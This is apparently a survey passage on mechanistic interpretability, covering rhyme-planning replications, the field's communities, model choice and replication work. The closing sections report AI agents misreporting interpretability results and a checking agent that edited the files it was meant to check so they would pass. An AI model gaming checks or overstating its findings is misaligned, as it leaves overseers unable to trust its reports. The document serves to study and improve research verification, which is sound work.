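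An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt lead to one another and to the output. To calculate it, researchers hold the attention weights and the scale of the normalisation at the values they had in that run. At a single position, the amount that a source feature $s$ adds to the input of a later target feature $t$ is then

$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the direction it writes and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. If the source has an activation of 4 and the two directions have a dot product of 0.5, it adds 2. Between positions, the fixed attention weights enter the product as well. The graph therefore can't explain why a head attended where it did.

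The open library circuit-tracer computes these graphs and lets users edit the features in them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies it to five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using ordinary transcoders rather than cross-layer ones. One prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are already active at "is" and lead to features that favour "an" over "a". Switching off such planning features made the model less likely to produce "an". The two smallest models always produced "a".

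### The experiment on four small models

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the rhyme finding on one consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. It covered four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six open cross-layer transcoders. Its main experiment used seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

Anthropic had found its features by tracing back from a finished line with an attribution graph. No available tool could do this for these transcoders on such a card, so Jacopin worked from the features' outputs, keeping those that push the model towards a clear English word and grouping them by rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. One ended with "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and added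 one for "around", testing this at every token position and at eight strengths.

| Model and transcoder | Probability of the added word before | At the best position and strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000011 | 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 0.00000005 | 0.482 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, development version | 0.0000003 | 0.009 |
| Best of the four other Qwen3 combinations | 0.00000003 | 0.0000045 |

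The bottom row shows a 157-fold increase, but the word is still far too unlikely to appear in practice. Only the first two combinations changed what the model would write.

As in Haiku, the edit worked at just one position in each of the seven combinations. But that position was the last token of the prompt in six of them and the token before it in the seventh, and edits at the newlines had no effect. In a larger set of 444 pairings of a prompt with an added feature, 247 showed a detectable effect, always at the last token. This doesn't require a plan, because a feature that pushes the model towards "around" has its most direct effect just before the next word. Randomly chosen features also usually had their greatest effect there, though it was much weaker.

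With only one word missing, the model had little left to plan, so Jacopin cut the prompts at the newline before the last line, made the edit there, and had the model write the whole line. Four combinations produced 8,640 lines. In the Gemma combination from the table, 703 of 720 edited lines began with "around". Only 38 ended with a word from the rhyme group of "around", compared with 21 of 720 without the edit, and some of the 38 repeated "around" at the end. Without such repeats, the counts were 23 and 17, a difference that chance could easily explain. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the added word and keeps the poem's own rhyme.

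Jacopin also checked every active feature at the newlines, in case the search had missed some. Features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line.

The last test, done without a transcoder, used pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline except for the final word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin patched the newline's whole residual stream from one poem into the second at every layer. The second poem then took the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The test could have detected an effect of about 1.4%. The newline vectors of the two poems differed, so the newline carried some information about the rhyme word, but the model didn't seem to use it for the rhyme. Jacopin could run this test only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B seldom rhymed on poems of this form.

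### Larger open models

Jacopin interprets the result as a sign that planning may appear only in larger models. This fits the title of Hanna and Ameisen's paper, but their results are less clear for rhyme than for "a" and "an". They weakened the features for one rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those for another. The Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model rhymes only about 60% of the time without any intervention. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning.

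They also looked for backward planning, in which the model chooses the earlier words of a line to suit its ending. If the model does this, a line written under steering should lead up to the new rhyme better than the original line does. But when they removed the last word from both lines and steered the model again, it gave the new rhyme about equally often after either line. Their graphs suggest that the model writes most of the line with little planning, detects that the line is about to end, and attends back to the first line to get the rhyme.

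Maar and colleagues concluded that planning is universal among language models with at least a billion parameters, which seems to contradict Jacopin. In 23 open models, they computed the average difference between activations on lines with one rhyme and lines with another. Adding this difference at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme of the second. But that alone doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation, because a model that retrieves the rhyme only when generating the second line's last word would show the same effect. The same objection applies to Hanna and Ameisen's test of forward planning.

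Another test by Maar and colleagues gives better evidence. They took the second lines that models had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the model finish what was left. Every model produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the lines led up to their rhymes to some extent. The models might achieve this by adjusting only the last few words. For example, Hanna and Ameisen found that in some couplets by the largest Qwen3 model they studied, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

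Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the newline directly in 14 models from three families. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the newline in the largest model of each family. The researchers then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme, at all layers, and counted how often the model produced that rhyme:

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the newline |
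|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B used the newline. Patching single layers worked at the rhyme word up to about layer 30 and at the newline after that. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the transfer. The rates behind this comparison come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other 13 models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

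So size can't fully explain Jacopin's result, because a model with 70 billion parameters doesn't use the newline either. Something about Gemma 3's training or architecture presumably matters too, but Ma and Rui don't say what. Their result makes Anthropic's finding more plausible, since at least one open model does something similar. It is also evidence that language models don't generally store a planned rhyme at the newline.

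### What a fair test needs

None of these failures refutes the original claim, which was about Haiku. Jacopin estimates that the four small models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku, and their transcoders have 10 to 2,000 times fewer features. Searching for features by their output could also miss one that represents a word as a distant goal, because it favours features that make the model write the word immediately. The patching test avoids that problem, but only for Gemma 2 2B.

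Some of the uncertainty comes from what Anthropic left out. According to Jacopin, the original report doesn't give the strength of its edits or the probabilities before them, and its figures are interactive rather than numerical. These details can decide the outcome. In Jacopin's experiments, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the combination, and replacing a single added feature in one Qwen3 combination changed the effect from a 3.5-fold increase to a 33,860-fold one. An outsider who gets no effect therefore can't tell whether the mechanism is missing or the setting is wrong.

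A laboratory that wants others to test such a claim should therefore publish at least:

- the prompts, including those on which the method found nothing
- the procedure for choosing features, and how much the result changes with other reasonable choices
- the strength of each edit, with the probabilities before and after it
- the exact point in the network where the transcoder reads its input.

The last item caused an error in Jacopin's earlier work. The code read activations from after the MLP instead of before it, which made three rhyme features appear active at the last token. At the correct point, all three were exactly zero.

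Outsiders also need to report the smallest effect they could have detected, as Jacopin does. Otherwise a failure to find something may only mean that the experiment was too small.

The induction-head paper was much easier to test because it defined its subject by a procedure that works on any transformer. For rhymes, the obvious next step is to try Anthropic's full method on Gemma 3 27B, for which Google DeepMind has published transcoders. Even a clear success there wouldn't settle what Haiku does. To settle that, Anthropic would have to run the outsiders' tests on Haiku itself. It could start by patching the newline between two nearly identical poems, which would take little work.

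## Who joined the field, and which models they studied

Much of the outside testing came from people with few resources. Tom Lieberum was a master's student when he looked for induction heads in GPT-2, and Jacopin tested rhyme planning on one consumer graphics card. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that mechanistic interpretability takes fewer resources than other fields and resembles open-source software development. These low requirements have let many people from outside machine learning join the field, but they have also kept much of the work on models that fit on a small machine.

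### Ways into the field

Neel Nanda produced much of the early teaching material. When he recorded his 2023 interview with AXRP, he was working independently and making resources to help the field grow. In December 2022 he had posted *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, graded by difficulty, on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. For many of the easier problems, a beginner needed only a small released model and an existing notebook, a document that mixes explanations with code the reader can run and change. Notebooks remain a common starting point, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues released a set that reproduces key findings from the methods in their survey.

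ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a course in London whose materials are free online. Its exercises include building a transformer, finding induction heads and working through the IOI circuit. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of the interpretability material, also led the study of copy suppression in GPT-2 small. Lan and colleagues praise courses like ARENA for teaching people to run experiments well, but point out that they don't teach how to audit a finished study.

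Mentored programmes offer more support to far fewer people. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) as a key way into interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Scholars spend a few months on a research project with an experienced mentor. LASR Labs runs a similar programme, with supervisors from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and British universities. Such programmes typically accept 1% to 5% of applicants.

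Neuronpedia requires no code. Johnny Lin launched the website in 2023 as a game in which visitors explained what neurons in GPT-2 small respond to. It grew into a browser for SAE latents, including those of Gemma Scope. The page for a latent lists the texts that activate it most strongly, the tokens it makes more likely and an automatic description. A visitor can form a hypothesis in minutes, but only from the texts on the page, which don't reveal exceptions caused by absorption.

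Nobody seems to have counted how many people came in by each route. The author list in Sharkey and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a rough idea of where some of them work. It includes people from MATS, EleutherAI and Decode Research, and more from Apollo Research, a small safety organisation, than from Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

### From a forum post to the literature

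The logit lens came from a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, who described it on LessWrong in August 2020. In GPT-2's middle layers it often found a sensible guess at the next word, which later layers refined. Researchers soon used the method widely and found its limits. Early layers may store information in directions that the unembedding can't read, in which case the lens returns nonsense. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which first translates each layer's vector $x_\ell$ with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$:

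$$\text{logit lens: } x_\ell W_U \qquad\qquad \text{tuned lens: } (x_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the result is close to the model's final prediction. This works on more models but is less simple than the original, because the translation could pick up correlations that the model itself doesn't use. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention the criticism, which applies to probes in general, that the logit lens gives a very incomplete causal explanation. Barez and colleagues now give the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens a section each.

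In a 2023 Alignment Forum post, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak presented a circuit that completes Python docstrings, the comments that explain what a function does. They found it in one of Nanda's small attention-only models, which has four layers. If a function takes the arguments `load`, `size` and `file`, and its docstring has described the first two, the model should continue with `file`. Conmy and colleagues used the circuit as one of their tests of ACDC. Heimersheim later joined Apollo Research and wrote the guide to activation patching with Nanda.

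Joseph Miller and Clement Neo began their project at a weekend hackathon run by the non-profit Apart Research. They wanted to know how GPT-2 large chooses between "a" and "an", which requires predicting something about the noun that follows. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), they traced much of the preference for "an" to a single neuron in a late layer. This explains how the model outputs "an" but not how it anticipates a word like "apple", a question closer to the one Hanna and Ameisen later studied in Qwen3.

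Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders then reimplemented the experiments behind several circuits that other researchers had published. Their paper, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), reports that small differences in how one ablates the rest of the model, such as removing whole components or only the connections between them, can change a circuit's faithfulness score considerably. Rerunning the original code would probably have reproduced the original scores, but rewriting it meant making every choice again, which made bugs and questionable decisions much easier to notice.

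### Two communities

Many of the newcomers didn't know that the field already existed. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers had been analysing what neural networks learn about grammar since at least 2016. Their first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and the ACL's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. The probing studies by Conneau, Tenney, and Hewitt and Liang belong to this tradition.

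Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 while studying image classifiers at OpenAI. At the time, most interpretability research on images produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from this work. The approach was new in computer vision, but when Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, switched to language models in 2021, other researchers studying those models already had similar goals and methods.

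The people who followed Anthropic's work often came from outside language research, and many cared about interpretability because they thought advanced AI could threaten humanity. Until the middle of 2023, they mostly shared results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because the findings might help developers build more powerful systems. Language researchers rarely read the forums, and little of this work appeared anywhere else they would look.

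When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, the older community complained that they were rediscovering known methods. Jacob Andreas of MIT said of one paper that "it's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found BlackboxNLP, objected that another paper ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that Nanda's popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The reading lists in popular tutorials started with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could follow one and never learn of the earlier work.

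The complaint is partly about credit, but the harm to the science matters more. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes could do surprisingly well on an untrained network. Seven years later, researchers trained SAEs on random transformers and found that automatic interpretability scores have a similar problem. If the field's researchers had remembered the first result, they would probably have run the second test much sooner.

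The second community also added to the first one's work, however. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from language research, say that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of attention by explaining how two heads work together instead of what one head attends to. They also find that researchers now more often support claims about attention with interventions.

Their main reply to the complaint is that the newcomers brought energy, people and money. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Sasha Rush, then a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that it was the topic that most excited people who had yet to start a PhD. Language researchers who needed students and grants had good reason to adopt the label, and many did. Andreas admitted to not fully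 understanding how mechanistic interpretability differed from other interpretability, and said the difference seemed to be mainly in "the authors' social network".

The two groups have since grown closer. Saphra and several other language researchers coauthored a paper with Barez that includes work from as early as the 1980s in the field's history. But Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that some of the money and people might leave if the safety community lost faith in interpretability. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since given up or scaled back their most ambitious aims, though both still work on interpretability.

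### Which models the papers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NNsight to make large models easier to study, surveyed 184 papers to see whether such a tool was needed. They took the papers from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues' primer on language models and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open model each paper studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%.

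February 2023 is a sensible starting point because Meta released its first LLaMA models that month, and the largest scored over 60%. Before then, most researchers had no strong open model to study. Recording only the largest model in each paper also makes the field look better, since a paper with nine experiments on GPT-2 small and one on a much larger model counts as a study of the larger one.

Some models had no recorded MMLU score, so the survey gave them the score of their nearest neighbour. This is reasonable for GPT-2 models but strange for BERT, which wasn't designed to answer such questions. Both would score well under 40%, so the guesses probably don't change the main figure much.

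The choice of papers matters more, because the primer explains techniques, and researchers often demonstrate a new technique on a small model first. The primer also came out in the spring of 2024, so the count covers little more than a year of research after LLaMA, and some of those projects must have begun before LLaMA's release. The 60.6% is good evidence that researchers were slow to switch to stronger models, but we can't tell from it whether they have switched since.

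Two counts from 2026 are more recent but have a different scope. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic knowledge of transformers, up to July 2025. Of the 3,074 results they recorded, 30% concerned BERT itself, and BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT together accounted for 62%. Only 13% of the articles compared models that process text in both directions, like BERT, with models that predict the next word, like GPT-2. These figures cover several years, including the period when BERT was the obvious choice, and the number of articles per year peaked in 2022. The review also left out blog posts, where much of the safety community's work appeared.

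Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to extract every model named in 74,029 ACL papers, and a manual check of 100 papers found the extraction 94.6% accurate. Among open language models of known size, those with seven or eight billion parameters made up 44% of mentions, and the median was eight billion. These figures cover all of language research, so they don't measure which models interpretability researchers use. But GPT-2 small has about one sixty-fifth as many parameters as that median, which shows how unusual it has become as a research model.

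### Convenience and the case for small models

These counts support the criticism that researchers often study whichever models are easiest to run. Graichen and colleagues attribute the focus on BERT partly to its early availability, along with its strong performance and suitability for many questions. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think engineering is also an obstacle to studying models, especially those with much more than 70 billion parameters.

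A low MMLU score is a poor reason to reject a study, because MMLU doesn't measure whether the model can do the task the researcher wants to explain. GPT-2 small does hardly better than guessing on tests like MMLU, yet it gets almost every indirect object identification (IOI) prompt right, so it is a good model for learning how a transformer can do that task.

Small models also let researchers do more thorough work. Szablewski and colleagues could compare 157 model organisms because each had only about a billion parameters, and van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million when they trained extra seeds of Pythia because of the cost. For researchers with little money, a small model may be the only practical choice. Dong and colleagues found that in 2025, GDP per person was about 26% lower on average in countries where the share of papers using older models such as BERT was ten percentage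 points higher. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that requiring the largest models would exclude some researchers.

On the AXRP podcast, Nanda gave a different reason to prefer small models. He worried that interpretability research could help companies build more powerful AI, so he was more comfortable publishing explanations of circuits in small language models than work on fixing problems in the largest ones. As an example of this risk, he mentioned a new architecture that induction heads might have inspired.

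Downloadable models of any size have a clear advantage over commercial ones because researchers can keep using them after their developers stop offering them. In Dong and colleagues' sample, 71.6% of the papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had used at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement. A third had used a version that had already been shut down, so nobody outside the company can repeat those experiments exactly. GPT-2 small will remain available, with the same weights, for as long as someone keeps a copy.

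The case for small models is weakest when a mechanism appears only in larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt could not have separated induction heads from function vector heads using only the smallest Pythia, and of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only one, with 27 billion parameters, used the newline to plan a rhyme. It is therefore sensible to start with small models when they do the task well. Before making a claim about language models in general, a researcher should at least try the main experiment on a larger model from another developer, which is now much easier than it was in 2023.

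### Who checks the results

Replication brings little credit and has mostly depended on individuals who chose to do it, such as Baldwin, who rebuilt the linear probes for Othello-GPT. In *zroe1's Shortform* on LessWrong, zroe1 complained that one well-received AI safety paper was mostly false and got its good statistics from a very specific evaluation. The post didn't name the paper, so readers couldn't check the accusation. One reader offered $250 for an honest attempt at a replication and another $250 if the result failed to hold up.

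The complaint led to Second Look Research, an organisation that ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026 in which early-career researchers repeated AI safety studies. It recruited them through a post called *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*. The fellows ran into incomplete code and settings that differed from the papers, and writing up a result sometimes took longer than the engineering. Once a replication works, repeating it on a newly released model usually costs less than $5,000, so the group plans to do this regularly. Most of this work concerns models' behaviour rather than their internals.

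According to *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the view that online discussion already does the job assumes that outsiders will examine a paper closely enough to find its flaws and that its authors will accept valid criticism. Anyone can comment on a paper, and its authors can post a corrected version, but someone with 50 papers can hardly answer every objection to all of them.

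Lan and colleagues want to make such discussion more systematic. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results, and could revise them at any time. A page for each proposed guideline would collect the evidence for and against it. For example, a user might propose that every circuit study include a certain test, and others could link to experiments where the test gave misleading results. The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that relied on it.

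Their opening example is a dispute over networks that combine shuffles of cards. Two peer-reviewed papers disagreed until a third found that both were partly right. The example supports their case less than they suggest, because the three papers appeared within two years, and a new mathematical analysis and a stricter test resolved the dispute. No checklist would have supplied these. A platform might be more useful for smaller findings, such as a result disappearing with a different seed, because these seldom justify a paper and get lost in chat groups.

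Lan and colleagues expect people to contribute because the platform would give them a public record of their reviews and corrections, like the record programmers have of their code. In response to the objection that standards would stifle new ideas, they propose only minimal standards, which anyone could challenge. But the platform has no users yet, and they acknowledge that it depends on attracting some.

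Better tools could also make replication easier. The NNsight project is preparing tutorials that reproduce recent papers, and *MURANO* (2026) introduces software for building experiments as pipelines that other people can rerun.

### An AI agent that reruns the experiments

AI agents now produce interpretability studies themselves, which adds to the work that needs checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks a study by running its code as well as reading the report. The agent first uses the plan, code, data and report to check whether the conclusions follow from the results. It then tries to reproduce the results without access to the report, and tests whether the finding holds on new data or another model. At each stage it fills in a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

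They tried it on 30 studies, 20 written by AI agents and 10 by people. Of the AI-written studies, 10 tested a hypothesis from a published paper and 10 explored an open question. More than 90% of the 30 studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

The scoring rules make these figures look somewhat worse than they should. The agent evaluated each study three times, and a study passed a check only if it passed every time. Suppose a sound study has a 5% chance of failing a given check by mistake in any one run. With independent runs, its chance of failing that check overall is

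$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

and with four such checks, its chance of failing at least one is about 46%. But mistakes of this kind can't explain most of the failures, because the checks on whether the code runs and does what it should failed 60% of the time on average.

Some of the failures were serious. One AI agent, assigned to find the IOI circuit, concluded that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's lead for the correct name, so on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand kept 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion it remembered from its training data. In another study, an agent measured a circuit's performance on only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. This shortcut lowered the correlation it reported to 0.66, from 0.72 on the full set.

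The human-written studies had problems as well. One paper reported probing experiments and attacks on its method, but its repository didn't include the code for them. Another repository had a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. Neither problem means the paper's conclusions are wrong, but nobody can fully check the first paper using the released materials.

To test the agent, three of the paper's authors evaluated the same studies with the same checklists. They agreed with it more than 80% of the time. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems they had found, plus 51 they had missed. When it could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report, agreement fell to about 45%. These results are encouraging, but only one person evaluated each study, and people who helped design a checklist may interpret it more consistently than outside reviewers would.

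The agent was also faster, usually taking less than 30 minutes for an AI-written study and about an hour for a human-written one, while the human evaluators averaged 2.2 hours. The 20 problems that only the human evaluators found often required understanding what a claim covered. In one case, a report credited a neuron with an effect of +0.13 across a whole multilingual task, but the number came from the translation part alone.

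In early tests, the agent sometimes broke its instructions by editing the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass. Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and used version control to catch any changes. They report that stricter instructions almost eliminated the problem.
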